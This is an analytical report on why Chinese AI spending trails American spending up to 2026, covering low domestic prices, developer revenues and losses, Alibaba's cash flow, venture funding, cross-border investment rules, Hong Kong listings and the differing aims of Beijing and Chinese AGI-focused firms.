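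## Does the Chinese market pay too little to justify more?

Chinese customers pay far less for AI than American ones do, and this probably explains more of the spending gap up to 2025 than chip restrictions do. Companies build data centres when they expect to sell the computing at a profit, and in China they had reason to doubt they could. This explanation weakened in 2026, when revenue at several leading Chinese developers grew several times over and Alibaba reported more demand for computing than the market could supply.

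### Why computing earns less in China

Chinese businesses spend much less on software than American ones. *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* (Zhao, 2026) cites estimates of software spending in 2024 of $368.5 billion in the United States and $61.8 billion in China, or $2,284 and $84 per worker. Lower wages are part of the reason, since software that saves an hour of work is worth less where labour is cheaper. The figures may understate how much Chinese companies pay for AI, because many buy a complete project, with installation and customisation, instead of a subscription.

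Most companies use AI models through the cloud. In late 2025 Reuters cited research estimating that China accounted for a tenth of global cloud sales. Forecasters expected Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses to bring in over $100 billion each that financial year, and Alibaba's, the largest in China, to bring in $21 billion. Alibaba's cloud revenue has since grown to about $9 billion a quarter, but at that pace it would take nearly three years to bring in $100 billion.

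Consumers pay even less. ChatGPT Plus launched at $20 a month, whereas ByteDance has never charged consumers for its Doubao chatbot. Baidu stopped charging for its Ernie chatbot in April 2025, after DeepSeek offered a free one. Zhao explains that large companies can afford to give chatbots away because the chatbots bring in users, who earn them money through advertising and other services. Independent developers have no such business to cover the cost.

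Competition also keeps prices low. Alibaba competes with about a dozen other cloud companies, including Huawei and the state-owned mobile operators. In 2025 ByteDance cut Doubao's prices for software developers by 63%, to as little as $0.35 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost an average of $5.63, or 16 times as much, assuming equal input and output. GPT-5 was also a better model, so competition explains only part of the difference. After a 63% cut, a company has to sell 2.7 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, and producing them takes more computing.

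China's large cloud companies earn 90% to 95% of their revenue at home, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Lee reports. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can sell a new data centre's capacity to customers worldwide, while their Chinese competitors depend mostly on a domestic market where prices are low.

A fall in prices can make a data centre a bad investment. Suppose one costs 100 million yuan to build, earns 50 million a year and costs 17 million a year to run. It pays for itself in about three years, the payback period Alibaba's Eddie Wu expects for AI computing, according to 饶. If competition cuts prices by 30%, yearly revenue falls to 35 million and the payback takes about five and a half years, by which time the chips may be out of date.

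### What the developers earn

Moonshot's annualised revenue was about $300 million in June 2026, NDTV reported. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12.) Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to its securities filing, or an average of $300 million in less than two days.

However, Chinese AI companies' revenues rose quickly over the summer. Moonshot told investors that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion in August, after it released Kimi K3, and it aims to reach $2 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026). Z.ai (Zhipu) grew from $1 billion in early July to $1.6 billion in August (*营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己*, 虎嗅网, 2026). MiniMax passed $800 million (*上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*, 刘, 2026).

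| Company | Reported revenue in 2026 | Loss in the same period | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $142 million (first half) | $292 million (adjusted net loss) | $1.6 billion (August) |
| Moonshot | Not published | Not published | Over $1 billion (August) |
| MiniMax | $117 million (first half) | $293 million (adjusted net loss) | Over $800 million (August) |
| Anthropic | $17 billion (third quarter) | $567 million (operating loss) | $68 billion (quarter times four) |

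The three Chinese companies' combined revenue was running at about $3.4 billion a year in August, a twentieth of Anthropic's rate. A year earlier, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion a quarter, or $5.6 billion a year, so the three combined were more than a year behind Anthropic in revenue, although their best models were only months behind.

Even the $3.4 billion figure holds only if sales continue at August's rate. 刘 warns that annualised revenue is not the same as booked revenue, and Moonshot's August figure came just after a very popular launch. Z.ai's sales that month were about 900 million yuan, almost as much as in the first half of the year.

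The Chinese companies also lose much more relative to their revenue. Z.ai's first-half revenue rose by nearly 400%, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026), but it lost about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. MiniMax lost about $2.50 and Anthropic about three cents, although the companies don't measure their losses in quite the same way. Research spending is the main reason. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development, more than twice its revenue. Compared with a year earlier, its gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan and its research spending by about 540 million, so the added profit covered less than a third of the added research spending.

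Independent developers account for only part of China's AI revenue. Alibaba sold 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) of AI-related cloud products in the third quarter, an annual rate of about three times the three startups' combined revenue. The two totals overlap because AI developers rent computing from Alibaba.

### The strain on Alibaba

Alibaba's capital expenditure rose by 75% in April to June 2026, compared with a year earlier, and its net profit fell by 75%. ABC News' *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows* (2026) connected the two, but the link is weaker than the matching percentages suggest. A company spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it expects to use the building and the chips, rather than subtracting it all from profit in the quarter when it spends the money.

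Alibaba's profits in the June quarter of 2026 and the quarter after are a poor guide to whether AI pays, because changes in investment gains affected both. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) shows that net profit fell by 31.9 billion yuan. Losses at the division that builds its models and AI apps grew by 10.6 billion, equal to about a third of the fall. Smaller investment gains and a write-down of past acquisitions explain much of the rest. In the next quarter, profit more than tripled because of 73.3 billion yuan of interest and investment gains, as 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) explains.

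The strain is clearer in Alibaba's cash flow. Its operations brought in 22.9 billion yuan of cash in April to June, a third of its capital expenditure. Free cash flow was negative by 44.7 billion yuan that quarter and by 34.5 billion the next. In August Alibaba sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for AI, enough to cover most of the outflow in those two quarters. Wu expects Alibaba's cash flow to stay negative until the second half of 2028.

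Alibaba can afford this for some time, since it had 488 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September, enough for about three years at the recent rate. But the shopping business that pays for much of its AI is hardly growing. Advertising fees and commissions from merchants fell by 5% in the third quarter, or rose by 1% after adjusting for a change in how Alibaba records subsidies. Baidu is even less able to afford such spending, since its revenue fell by 4% in the second quarter and its net profit was only 2.3 billion yuan. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have much larger cloud businesses to support their spending.

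### How small budgets could reinforce themselves

Reuters argues that China's low AI spending is self-reinforcing. A company that spends little has less computing power, so its services are weaker. Fewer customers pay for them, returns stay low, and managers and shareholders become reluctant to fund the next data centre.

Low expected returns also make it more expensive to raise money. In late 2025 Alibaba's shares cost less than 20 times its expected annual earnings, compared with an average of 27 times for the four big American cloud and internet companies. A company that sells $10 billion of new shares at 20 times earnings gives the buyers a claim on $500 million of yearly earnings, compared with $370 million at 27 times. By November 2026 Alibaba's shares had fallen about 43% since the start of the year.

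The doubtful step in the argument is that small budgets lead to weak services. Moonshot built Kimi K3 with far less money than its American competitors and came within months of them. Less than two days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it was running out of computing power, turning away customers who wanted to pay. More money might have prevented this, but only if Moonshot could have obtained enough chips.

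Sales by InnoLight, a Chinese company that makes optical parts for data centres, are similarly ambiguous. Its overseas revenue rose by 210% in the first half of 2026 and its mainland revenue by less than 8%. Lee takes this as a sign of weaker demand in China, but a chip shortage would have the same effect, because data centres with fewer chips need fewer parts to connect them.

The loop is better at explaining why a gap would last than how it began, because American companies already had larger and richer markets before anyone sold chatbots. The loop also doesn't seem to be very strong. The ratio of American to Chinese capital expenditure appears to have fallen a little in 2026, when a very strong loop should have raised it.

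### Signs of change in 2026

Higher prices, demand for AI agents and foreign customers could break the loop. Each helped at least some Chinese companies in 2026.

Zhipu (Z.ai) said in its 2025 results that it had raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in February 2026, and claimed that the market was moving away from a "blind price war". The average price of its API roughly doubled between the start of the year and the end of August, while usage grew more than 40-fold, according to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*.

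Z.ai also says that its cost per token fell by about 80%. Suppose it had been breaking even on each token in January. With double the price and a fifth of the cost, its gross margin would have risen to

1 − 0.2/2 = 90%

The actual margin on Z.ai's API business in the first half was 24.6%, up from slightly below zero a year earlier. Either most of the improvement came late, or the 80% figure leaves out some costs. The business is becoming more profitable, but by less than Z.ai's price and cost figures suggest.

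The best Chinese models have partly escaped the price war. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $6 per million tokens on average, again assuming equal input and output, which is slightly more than GPT-5 cost a year earlier. Prices for weaker models are still falling. Z.ai charges about a tenth as much for GLM-5.3-Flash as for GLM-5.2, and MiniMax plans to cut prices once its next model is cheaper to run. Z.ai's chairman, Liu Debing, expects the price of any given level of ability to keep falling, while models that can do new kinds of work keep their pricing power (吕 (2026), in *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*).

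Much of the new demand comes from agents, especially coding agents, which use many more tokens than ordinary chats. Businesses now provide about 80% of MiniMax's annualised revenue, up from about 30% a year earlier. At Z.ai, usage by the ten largest customers grew 98-fold, more than twice as fast as total usage, so the company now depends more on a few buyers.

卜 (2026) reports in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* that MiniMax earned 60.8% of its first-half revenue outside mainland China. The share fell from 72% a year earlier because mainland revenue grew even faster than foreign revenue, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million. The mainland amounts are small, but they are evidence against the idea that Chinese customers won't pay.

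Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing rose by 53% in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue from outside customers rose by 64% (Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026)). The division's operating margin, by Alibaba's own measure, rose from about 7% in the second quarter of 2025 to 12% a year later and 14.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Forecasts that Reuters cited in 2025 put the margin at only 9.2% in 2027.

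Wu nevertheless lowered the cloud growth target for the following year to between 30% and 45%. He attributed the cut to the new US rule on overseas computing and said demand for computing still exceeded supply. Alibaba's long-term target, which it may cut, is more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, and the company expects its chip business, T-Head, to provide most of its new AI computing after 2027, according to 财新网's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). Analysts at Mizuho, a Japanese bank, think the shortage could support cloud prices and margins. If so, chip restrictions would limit Alibaba's investment but raise its return on each chip.

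Excess demand is weak evidence of a healthy market when companies sell below cost. Alibaba's division for models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, partly because its free Qwen app costs more to run as people use it more. The cloud division's results are better evidence, since its profit rose as it grew. But some of its customers are AI developers spending their investors' money, and they would buy less if that funding ran out.

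### Revenue given away, and America's unproven returns

Chinese developers' revenue is low partly because they choose to release open-weight models. Other companies can sell access to these models and keep the money, so a developer's own sales understate what customers pay to use them. Moonshot is trying to recover some of this revenue. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to the model must sign a separate agreement once it earns more than $20 million from those sales within 12 months. Moonshot has also talked to Microsoft, Amazon and Google about taking 30% of their revenue from selling access. At that rate, the three would have to sell $3.3 billion of access a year for Moonshot to receive $1 billion.

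American companies haven't yet shown that their much larger spending will pay off either. To recover their 2026 capital expenditure of about $730 billion within three years, as Wu hopes to do at Alibaba, the four biggest spenders would need about $240 billion a year after running costs. Anthropic, which rents computing from several of them, brings in $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace and still made an operating loss. The comparison is harsh, because the four also use AI to improve their advertising and other products, and not all of their spending is for AI. But Lee warns that if revenue falls short, American companies will be left with debt, idle data centres and years of depreciation. In that case, part of the spending gap would be due to American overspending.

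## Why do private investors put so little into Chinese AI companies?

Private investors put little into Chinese AI companies mainly because they put little into Chinese startups of any kind. All the venture capital invested in China in 2025 came to less than a third of what American AI startups raised. American and Chinese limits on cross-border investment have added to the shortage, but most of the fall in funding came before them. Investment picked up quickly in 2026, when DeepSeek reportedly raised more in one round than the total private AI investment Stanford HAI counted for China in 2025.

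### What happened after 2021

A venture capital fund collects money from institutions such as pension funds and insurers and buys stakes in young companies. Most of those companies disappoint, so the fund depends on a few that grow very large. It usually has about ten years to sell its stakes and return the money.

For two decades, much of the venture money behind Chinese technology companies came from American pension funds and university endowments, according to a Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore. The venture funds that invested this money, known as "dollar funds", typically did so through a holding company somewhere like the Cayman Islands. The holding company could later sell shares in New York or Hong Kong. China also has yuan funds, which raise their money at home, often from local governments and state-owned companies.

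A regulatory campaign then showed investors how quickly Beijing could destroy the value of a stake. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing, two days before its shares were due to start trading. In July 2021 they began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York, and the government banned companies from making a profit on tutoring in school subjects.

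The figures below come from *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a research note for the investment database PitchBook. The last column is AI funding divided by AI's share.

| Year | Venture capital for Chinese AI companies | AI's share of Chinese venture capital | All Chinese venture capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | | |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | | |
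| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 11.7% | About $67 billion |
| 2024 | $11.0 billion | 20.5% | About $54 billion |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 19.6% | About $54 billion |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 38.1% | About $24 billion |

The campaign doesn't fully explain the fall in funding. Chinese AI funding reached its record in 2021, when the campaign was already under way, and halved only in 2022, when rising interest rates were drawing money away from startups in many countries. China stands out for its weak recovery. American AI funding soared after ChatGPT came out, while Chinese AI funding in 2025 was still less than half its peak.

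Venture funding for Chinese AI companies nevertheless rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while funding for all other Chinese startups fell by about a quarter.

Young companies have lost the most investment. Early-stage AI deals, which pay for a startup's first years of growth, fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025. Investors have preferred larger deals with established companies, so it is now harder for a new developer to raise as much as Moonshot did in 2024, when it was about a year old.

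### State investors and repayment clauses

As other investors withdrew, the state became more important. Tng and George report that government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025. Most of the 1,013 deals that year still had no government investor, but state money was especially common in semiconductors.

State funds are an imperfect replacement for private ones. State guidance funds have historically paid out only about half of the money committed to them, according to Georgetown University research that Zhao cites. Their managers may also have to answer for losing public money, which is a problem in a business where most investments disappoint.

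Investors in China often protect themselves with a redemption clause. It obliges the company, and sometimes the founder personally, to buy back the investor's shares with interest if the company misses a target, such as listing by a certain date. If a fund invests 100 million yuan at 8% a year and the company misses a five-year deadline to list, the fund can demand about 147 million yuan, as if it had made a loan. A founder who might have to repay that money has good reason to choose a product that will sell soon over an expensive attempt to train a better model.

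It is unclear how much this has held back frontier AI. The developers that investors most want to fund can probably refuse the harshest terms, so the clauses likely matter more for lesser-known startups that might have competed with them.

### American limits

The United States restricts investment in Chinese AI as well as exports of chips. President Biden ordered the investment restrictions in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule bans Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems for certain uses or with more than a set amount of training compute. For some less sensitive systems, investors only have to notify the Treasury.

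The ban's main compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking each took less than half of that to train. On compute alone, then, neither would have triggered the ban, although both were among China's best models when they came out.

The rule may soon become much stricter. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025, and on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed banning investment in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system", as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains. Despite its name, the term covers anything that runs on an AI model, including agent software, industrial robots and drones, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. The Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because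 AI was changing too fast for any single number to identify advanced models.

The proposal would also cover companies outside China if a Chinese person can direct their management. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury has in mind cases like Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved to Singapore and took money from the American venture firm Benchmark. The public can comment until 7 December, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until a new rule takes effect, the two tiers remain in force.

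The existing rule has not stopped all American investment. The US Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that investors sent about 100 notifications covering AI and semiconductors in the first 21 months. This count is little guide to how many deals the rule prevented, because an investor who drops a deal has nothing to report.

Venture funding for Chinese AI companies had already fallen by two-thirds between 2021 and 2023, before the rule existed. In 2025, the rule's first year in force, funding fell by only 5%. Deals that included a foreign investor made up 7.1% of the value of Chinese AI deals that year, up from 3.7% in 2023.

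Deals with foreign investors made up only about 10% of the total value even at their height, between 2018 and 2021. That would be roughly $2.3 billion in 2021, compared with $0.7 billion in 2025. The $1.6 billion difference is about an eighth of the fall in AI funding between those years. However, PitchBook may count a Beijing firm that manages American pension money as a domestic investor, in which case the loss of foreign money was larger.

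### China's own limits

Foreign investors were returning in early 2026. Deals that included them made up 21.6% of the value of Chinese AI deals up to 12 April but less than 3% of the number, so a few large rounds must account for most of that share.

Later that month, Reuters reported in *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that Chinese regulators had told several private technology companies, including Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it. The regulators had also decided on similar restrictions for ByteDance.

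Beijing had already restricted Hong Kong listings by "red chips", Chinese companies incorporated overseas. That undermined the way dollar funds usually get their money back. It also forced Moonshot to unwind its overseas holding company before it could apply for a listing (Osawa, in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*). An American fund's investment in a Chinese developer can now be illegal both for the fund under US rules and for the developer under Chinese ones.

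### Getting the money out

Venture investors make money when they sell their stakes, usually after the company lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it. The longer this takes, the lower their annual return. An investor who triples their money in five years earns about 25% a year, but one who needs ten years earns only 12%. In China, the median time for an AI company to be listed or acquired rose from five or six years in the late 2010s to nearly ten by 2025, according to Tng and George.

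The value of these sales and listings also fell, from $75.1 billion in 2021 to $8.3 billion in 2023. The 2021 total was unusually high because most of it came from the video app Kuaishou, which was worth $61.7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong. Companies can still list in New York, but they raise little there. The self-driving company WeRide raised only $120 million when it went public there in 2024 at a valuation of $4.3 billion.

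Investors regained a way to cash out in January 2026, when four Chinese AI and chip companies listed in Hong Kong within eight days. Two of them, the model developers Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax, together raised about $1.2 billion, or 3% of OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Listing date | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Amount raised | $558 million | $619 million |
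| Issue price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Highest price | HK$2,980 (June) | HK$1,330 (March) |
| Low on 22 October | HK$447 | HK$159.10 |
| October low compared with issue price | 285% higher | 4% lower |

The prices for 22 October come from 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026). Zhipu shares were still worth nearly four times their issue price that day, but 85% less than at their peak.

Many early backers could not sell when share prices peaked because they had agreed to lock-ups, which stop shareholders from selling for a set period after a listing. In July, the South China Morning Post article *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) reported that shares worth $11.5 billion were about to become available for sale. Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares had already peaked by then.

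第一财经 attributed much of the decline to the shares no longer being scarce. In January, investors who wanted shares in a Chinese model developer in Hong Kong had very few choices, so they paid extra. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had applied to list in the United States, and Moonshot and StepFun were preparing to list in Hong Kong. New models were coming out almost every week, so no developer could count on staying ahead for long. Investors had also hoped that Zhipu's next release would be a larger flagship, but GLM-5.3 was the same size as the previous model.

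Moonshot's valuation rose while those shares fell. Investors valued it at $10 billion in January and over $30 billion in July (Stanciuc, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, 2026). By September its valuation was $50 billion, and it had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing that would raise about $3 billion (China Money Network, *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, 2026). The timing depends on regulators. Buyers have reason to be cautious, since MiniMax's shares fell below their issue price even though its revenue almost quadrupled in the first half of the year.

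### The rebound in 2026

Lee reports that Chinese AI startups raised $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 185% more than a year earlier. PitchBook's figure is much lower, at $9.1 billion up to 12 April, so the size of the rebound depends on the source.

Little of PitchBook's total went to companies that build frontier models. Four deals made up 45% of it. The largest was $2 billion for Rokid, which makes smart glasses, and another $787 million went to Earendil Labs, which develops drugs. The other two went to model developers, Moonshot ($700 million) and StepFun ($567 million), and together made up about 14% of the total.

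DeepSeek's fundraising later in the year was on a different scale. The company had long relied on the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. When it took outside money in a round reported in June, Liang kept control by leading the round himself, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

DeepSeek raised a second round in the autumn. Company records from November value it at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. DeepSeek has not said how much it raised, but earlier reports said it sought 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion ($15.7 billion) because of strong investor demand. The records support that figure, since the new investors' 17.3% stake would be worth about 106 billion yuan at that valuation.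 The round is the largest venture financing by any Chinese AI company.

Most of the largest backers were not traditional venture firms. Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each provided about 9.6% of the money, and the state-owned operator China Mobile provided about 7.7%. China Telecom, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker Vivo also invested. Companies like these may want access to DeepSeek's technology as much as a financial return, so they can be more patient than a fund that must repay its own investors within ten years.

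The round shows that capital is no longer scarce for China's most admired developers. It is much weaker evidence about other startups, most of which have neither DeepSeek's reputation nor a billionaire founder.

### How much of the gap is specific to AI?

American AI companies could attract more venture capital because America has a larger venture market or because its investors put a larger share of their money into AI. The two effects multiply:

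ratio of AI funding = ratio of total venture capital × ratio of AI's shares

CICC's figure of $175 billion for American AI companies in 2025 is about 17 times PitchBook's $10.5 billion for Chinese ones. (CICC's own ratio was 29 to 1. PitchBook's definition of AI is probably broader, as its list of the largest deals includes an electric-car maker.)

The gap in AI investment comes more from the size of China's venture capital market than from the share of it that goes to AI, unless AI took more than about 80% of American venture capital in 2025. If AI took half, the American market was about 6.5 times as large as China's, and AI's share of it was about 2.6 times as large. If AI took two-thirds, the figures are 4.9 and 3.4. If Chinese investors had put two-thirds of their money into AI that year, Chinese AI companies would have received about $36 billion, and American ones would still have received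 nearly five times as much.

The AI-specific part of the gap depends heavily on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which raised about two-thirds of the money that went to AI startups worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. All other AI startups together raised $83.5 billion. Counting every startup outside China as American, which overstates the American lead, gives a ratio of 15 to 1 using Lee's figure for China, or 27 to 1 using PitchBook's. Without the three companies, those ratios fall to about 4 to 1 and 8 to 1.

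Leaving out these three companies would give a misleading measure of what each country spends on frontier models, because they build those models. But it shows that the rest of the American startup market has a much smaller lead over China's. The three raised an average of about $57 billion each in that quarter, more than three and a half times DeepSeek's record round.

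## Do China's companies and government want to spend as America does?

China's government and America's leading developers have different goals for AI, but this probably explains only a small part of the spending gap. Beijing mainly plans to get AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. But Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's most important developers, say they want AI that equals or surpasses people, and both raised billions of dollars in 2026 to pursue it.

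### What Beijing is asking for

The leading American developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a person. In the April 2026 testimony, Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers instead want AI to be a general-purpose technology that makes many industries more productive, much as electricity did.

The government's main AI programme is "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, launched in August 2025. It sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services, government and international cooperation, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that China's latest five-year plan has similar aims and adds self-reliance in chips. The government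 also subsidises businesses' use of AI models, and three provinces and regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half.

Chinese official documents use a term often translated as "artificial general intelligence". Luong points out that the term means AI with a broad range of abilities, which need not match a person's. Its use alone is therefore poor evidence that Beijing has joined a race to AGI.

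Companies do most of the spending in both countries, so Beijing's aims can explain the spending gap only if they change what companies do. Wide adoption of AI also takes a lot of computing, so a country could spend as much on running ordinary models for a billion people as on training the best model.

Luong's answer is that most everyday work doesn't need a large model. Nvidia researchers estimate that small, specialised models cost 10 to 30 times less to run. If they did 80% of the work at a twentieth of the cost, the total bill would fall to

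0.2 + 0.8/20 = 24%

of what it would be with large models alone. But people use more of a service when it gets cheaper, and Alibaba still had more demand for computing in late 2026 than it could meet.

### The companies that want AGI

Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions to China's practical approach. On 24 September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in a speech that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and would lead to superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans. ChinaTalk (2025) called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted that idea.

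Wu also predicted that the world would invest more than $4 trillion in AI over five years, according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. He was speaking at Alibaba's own technology conference, and Alibaba sells computing, so it has a reason to predict a boom in demand. But it had already pledged 380 billion yuan in February 2025, more than it had spent on AI and cloud computing in the previous decade (Fortune).

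DeepSeek is more single-minded. In June 2026 it said it wanted to at least double the size of every department (Hale, 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*). It hoped to become a "driving force" in creating AGI (Xu, 2026, *DeepSeek on hiring spree*).

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently said much more in a meeting with investors in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine (Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), and Bloomberg could not verify it. The transcript's main points are probably accurate, though, because Bloomberg had separately reported that Liang promised investors he would pursue AGI and keep publishing DeepSeek's models (Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

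Liang wanted larger models, and said that DeepSeek was short of computing power, not willingness (台灣產經新聞網's *DeepSeek押注AGI路線 創辦人梁文峰：克制本身就是戰略* (2026)). In the transcript, he calls restraint a strategy, but his examples are about which products to make, not how much to spend. DeepSeek would not build video generators or a popular consumer app, because he considers them distractions from AGI. He also thought American companies were worse at controlling costs because they had never needed to be good at it, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*.

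Liang was asking for money at the time, so he had a reason to blame a lack of resources. His answers were also inconsistent. He first said DeepSeek couldn't afford as much high-quality training data as its American competitors, but when an investor asked whether the new money would help, he said the real limit was time.

### Giving models away

Luong describes China's open-weight strategy as a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. A developer publishes a model, and other companies and researchers adapt it to their own needs. Many of them publish the results, which the original developer and its competitors can use in their next models.

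ByteDance adapted one of Alibaba's open models to describe videos, and in late 2025 ByteDance's version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. DeepSeek trained another Alibaba model on the output of its own R1 and claimed that the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini. By March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen series.

Luong expects a second loop in the physical economy. A factory that uses AI to inspect its products collects data that can improve the model, and a better model is useful in more factories. One factory in Guangdong saved more than a million yuan a year by using AI with high-definition cameras for quality inspection. China manufactures more than any other country, so it could collect a lot of this data. The models can be small, so US chip restrictions would do little to stop the loop.

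If the first loop works well, Chinese companies can share the cost of development and need less money for the same progress. But user data stays on the users' own computers, so a developer benefits from downloads of its model only if users publish their improvements or report problems. Factories have good reason to keep their production data private. The loops are therefore a more convincing explanation of why Chinese models spread than of why China would need less computing at the frontier.

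Liang also thinks China wastes resources because too many companies train their own large models. He expects only three or four to remain in serious competition. This duplication seems inconsistent with the idea that China saves money by sharing.

Open release has commercial motives too. Liang argues that openness and profit can coexist, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). Many businesses pay DeepSeek to run its published models, though it earns nothing from companies that run them on their own machines. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, so at least one leading developer decides model by model whether to release weights. Luong leaves unresolved whether China really prefers its approach or adopted it out of necessity.

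### Spillovers and "animal spirits"

A July 2026 commentary in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, explains the spending gap mainly through investors' behaviour. Its author argues that private companies invest less in AI than would be best for society because they can't collect most of the value it creates, which goes to customers and the rest of the economy.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 million yuan and earns its owner 90 million over its life, while other people gain 40 million from it. The country would be 30 million better off, but the owner would lose 10 million, so no sensible company would build it. Liang's remarks to investors support the premise that the owner receives only part of the benefit. He said companies building large models could never keep most of the profit, because too many of them compete.

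The author thinks American investors overcome this problem through what economists call "animal spirits", the optimism that leads people to invest without firm calculations. If investors wrongly expected the data centre to earn 120 million, they would build it and the country would gain. The commentary attributes nearly half of American economic growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI-related capital expenditure. It also puts the equity risk premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, at zero.

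Chinese investors are more cautious than American ones. One analysis attributes this partly to a long property slump and weak consumer demand, which have lowered companies' profit expectations. Cheaper labour also makes it less urgent to replace workers with AI, and US export controls make the best chips hard to buy.

None of these causes is a difference in aims. The author wants China to increase its AI spending urgently through state-backed finance and bank loans, and accepts that some of the money would be wasted. The waste could be large. Companies were using only 20% to 30% of data-centre capacity in the regions that offered cheap electricity in 2025, according to a report that Luong cites. At 25% use, each hour of useful computing costs four times as much to provide as in a full data centre, leaving aside savings on power.

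Spillovers should discourage investment in both countries, so they can't alone explain why China spends less. Chinese developers learn from American research without paying for it, which gives them some reason to let American companies spend first. American companies benefit in the same way when they build on Chinese open-weight models.

### Too much in one country, too little in the other

The July commentary argues that America risks investing too much and suffering a crash like the one that followed the dot-com boom, while China risks investing too little and falling permanently behind.

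Other writers are more concerned about the risk of an American AI bubble. Caixin's *How the U.S. AI Boom Echoes the Financial Crisis* (2026), another commentary, warns about borrowed money and opaque financing. Di Dongsheng, a Chinese scholar, expects the American bubble to burst and thinks China's AI industry is more resilient (Di, in *China's AI Strategy*). Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) discusses how a crash could help China catch up. JPMorganChase noted in May 2026 that the productivity gains needed to justify the investment had not yet appeared in the wider economy.

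Optimistic investors will fund useless data centres as well as useful ones. If they spend 100 million yuan on a project expecting it to return 120 million, but its total benefit to everyone in the country is only 50 million, the country loses half of what it spent. But a crash in America wouldn't prove that China had been right to spend less. American companies would still have the models they had trained, and someone would buy the data centres cheaply, although their chips would soon be out of date.

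### Preference or constraint?

A company that can't buy enough chips may describe its thrift as a strategy, so its public statements are weak evidence of what it wants. Its behavior when money or chips become easier or harder to get is better evidence.

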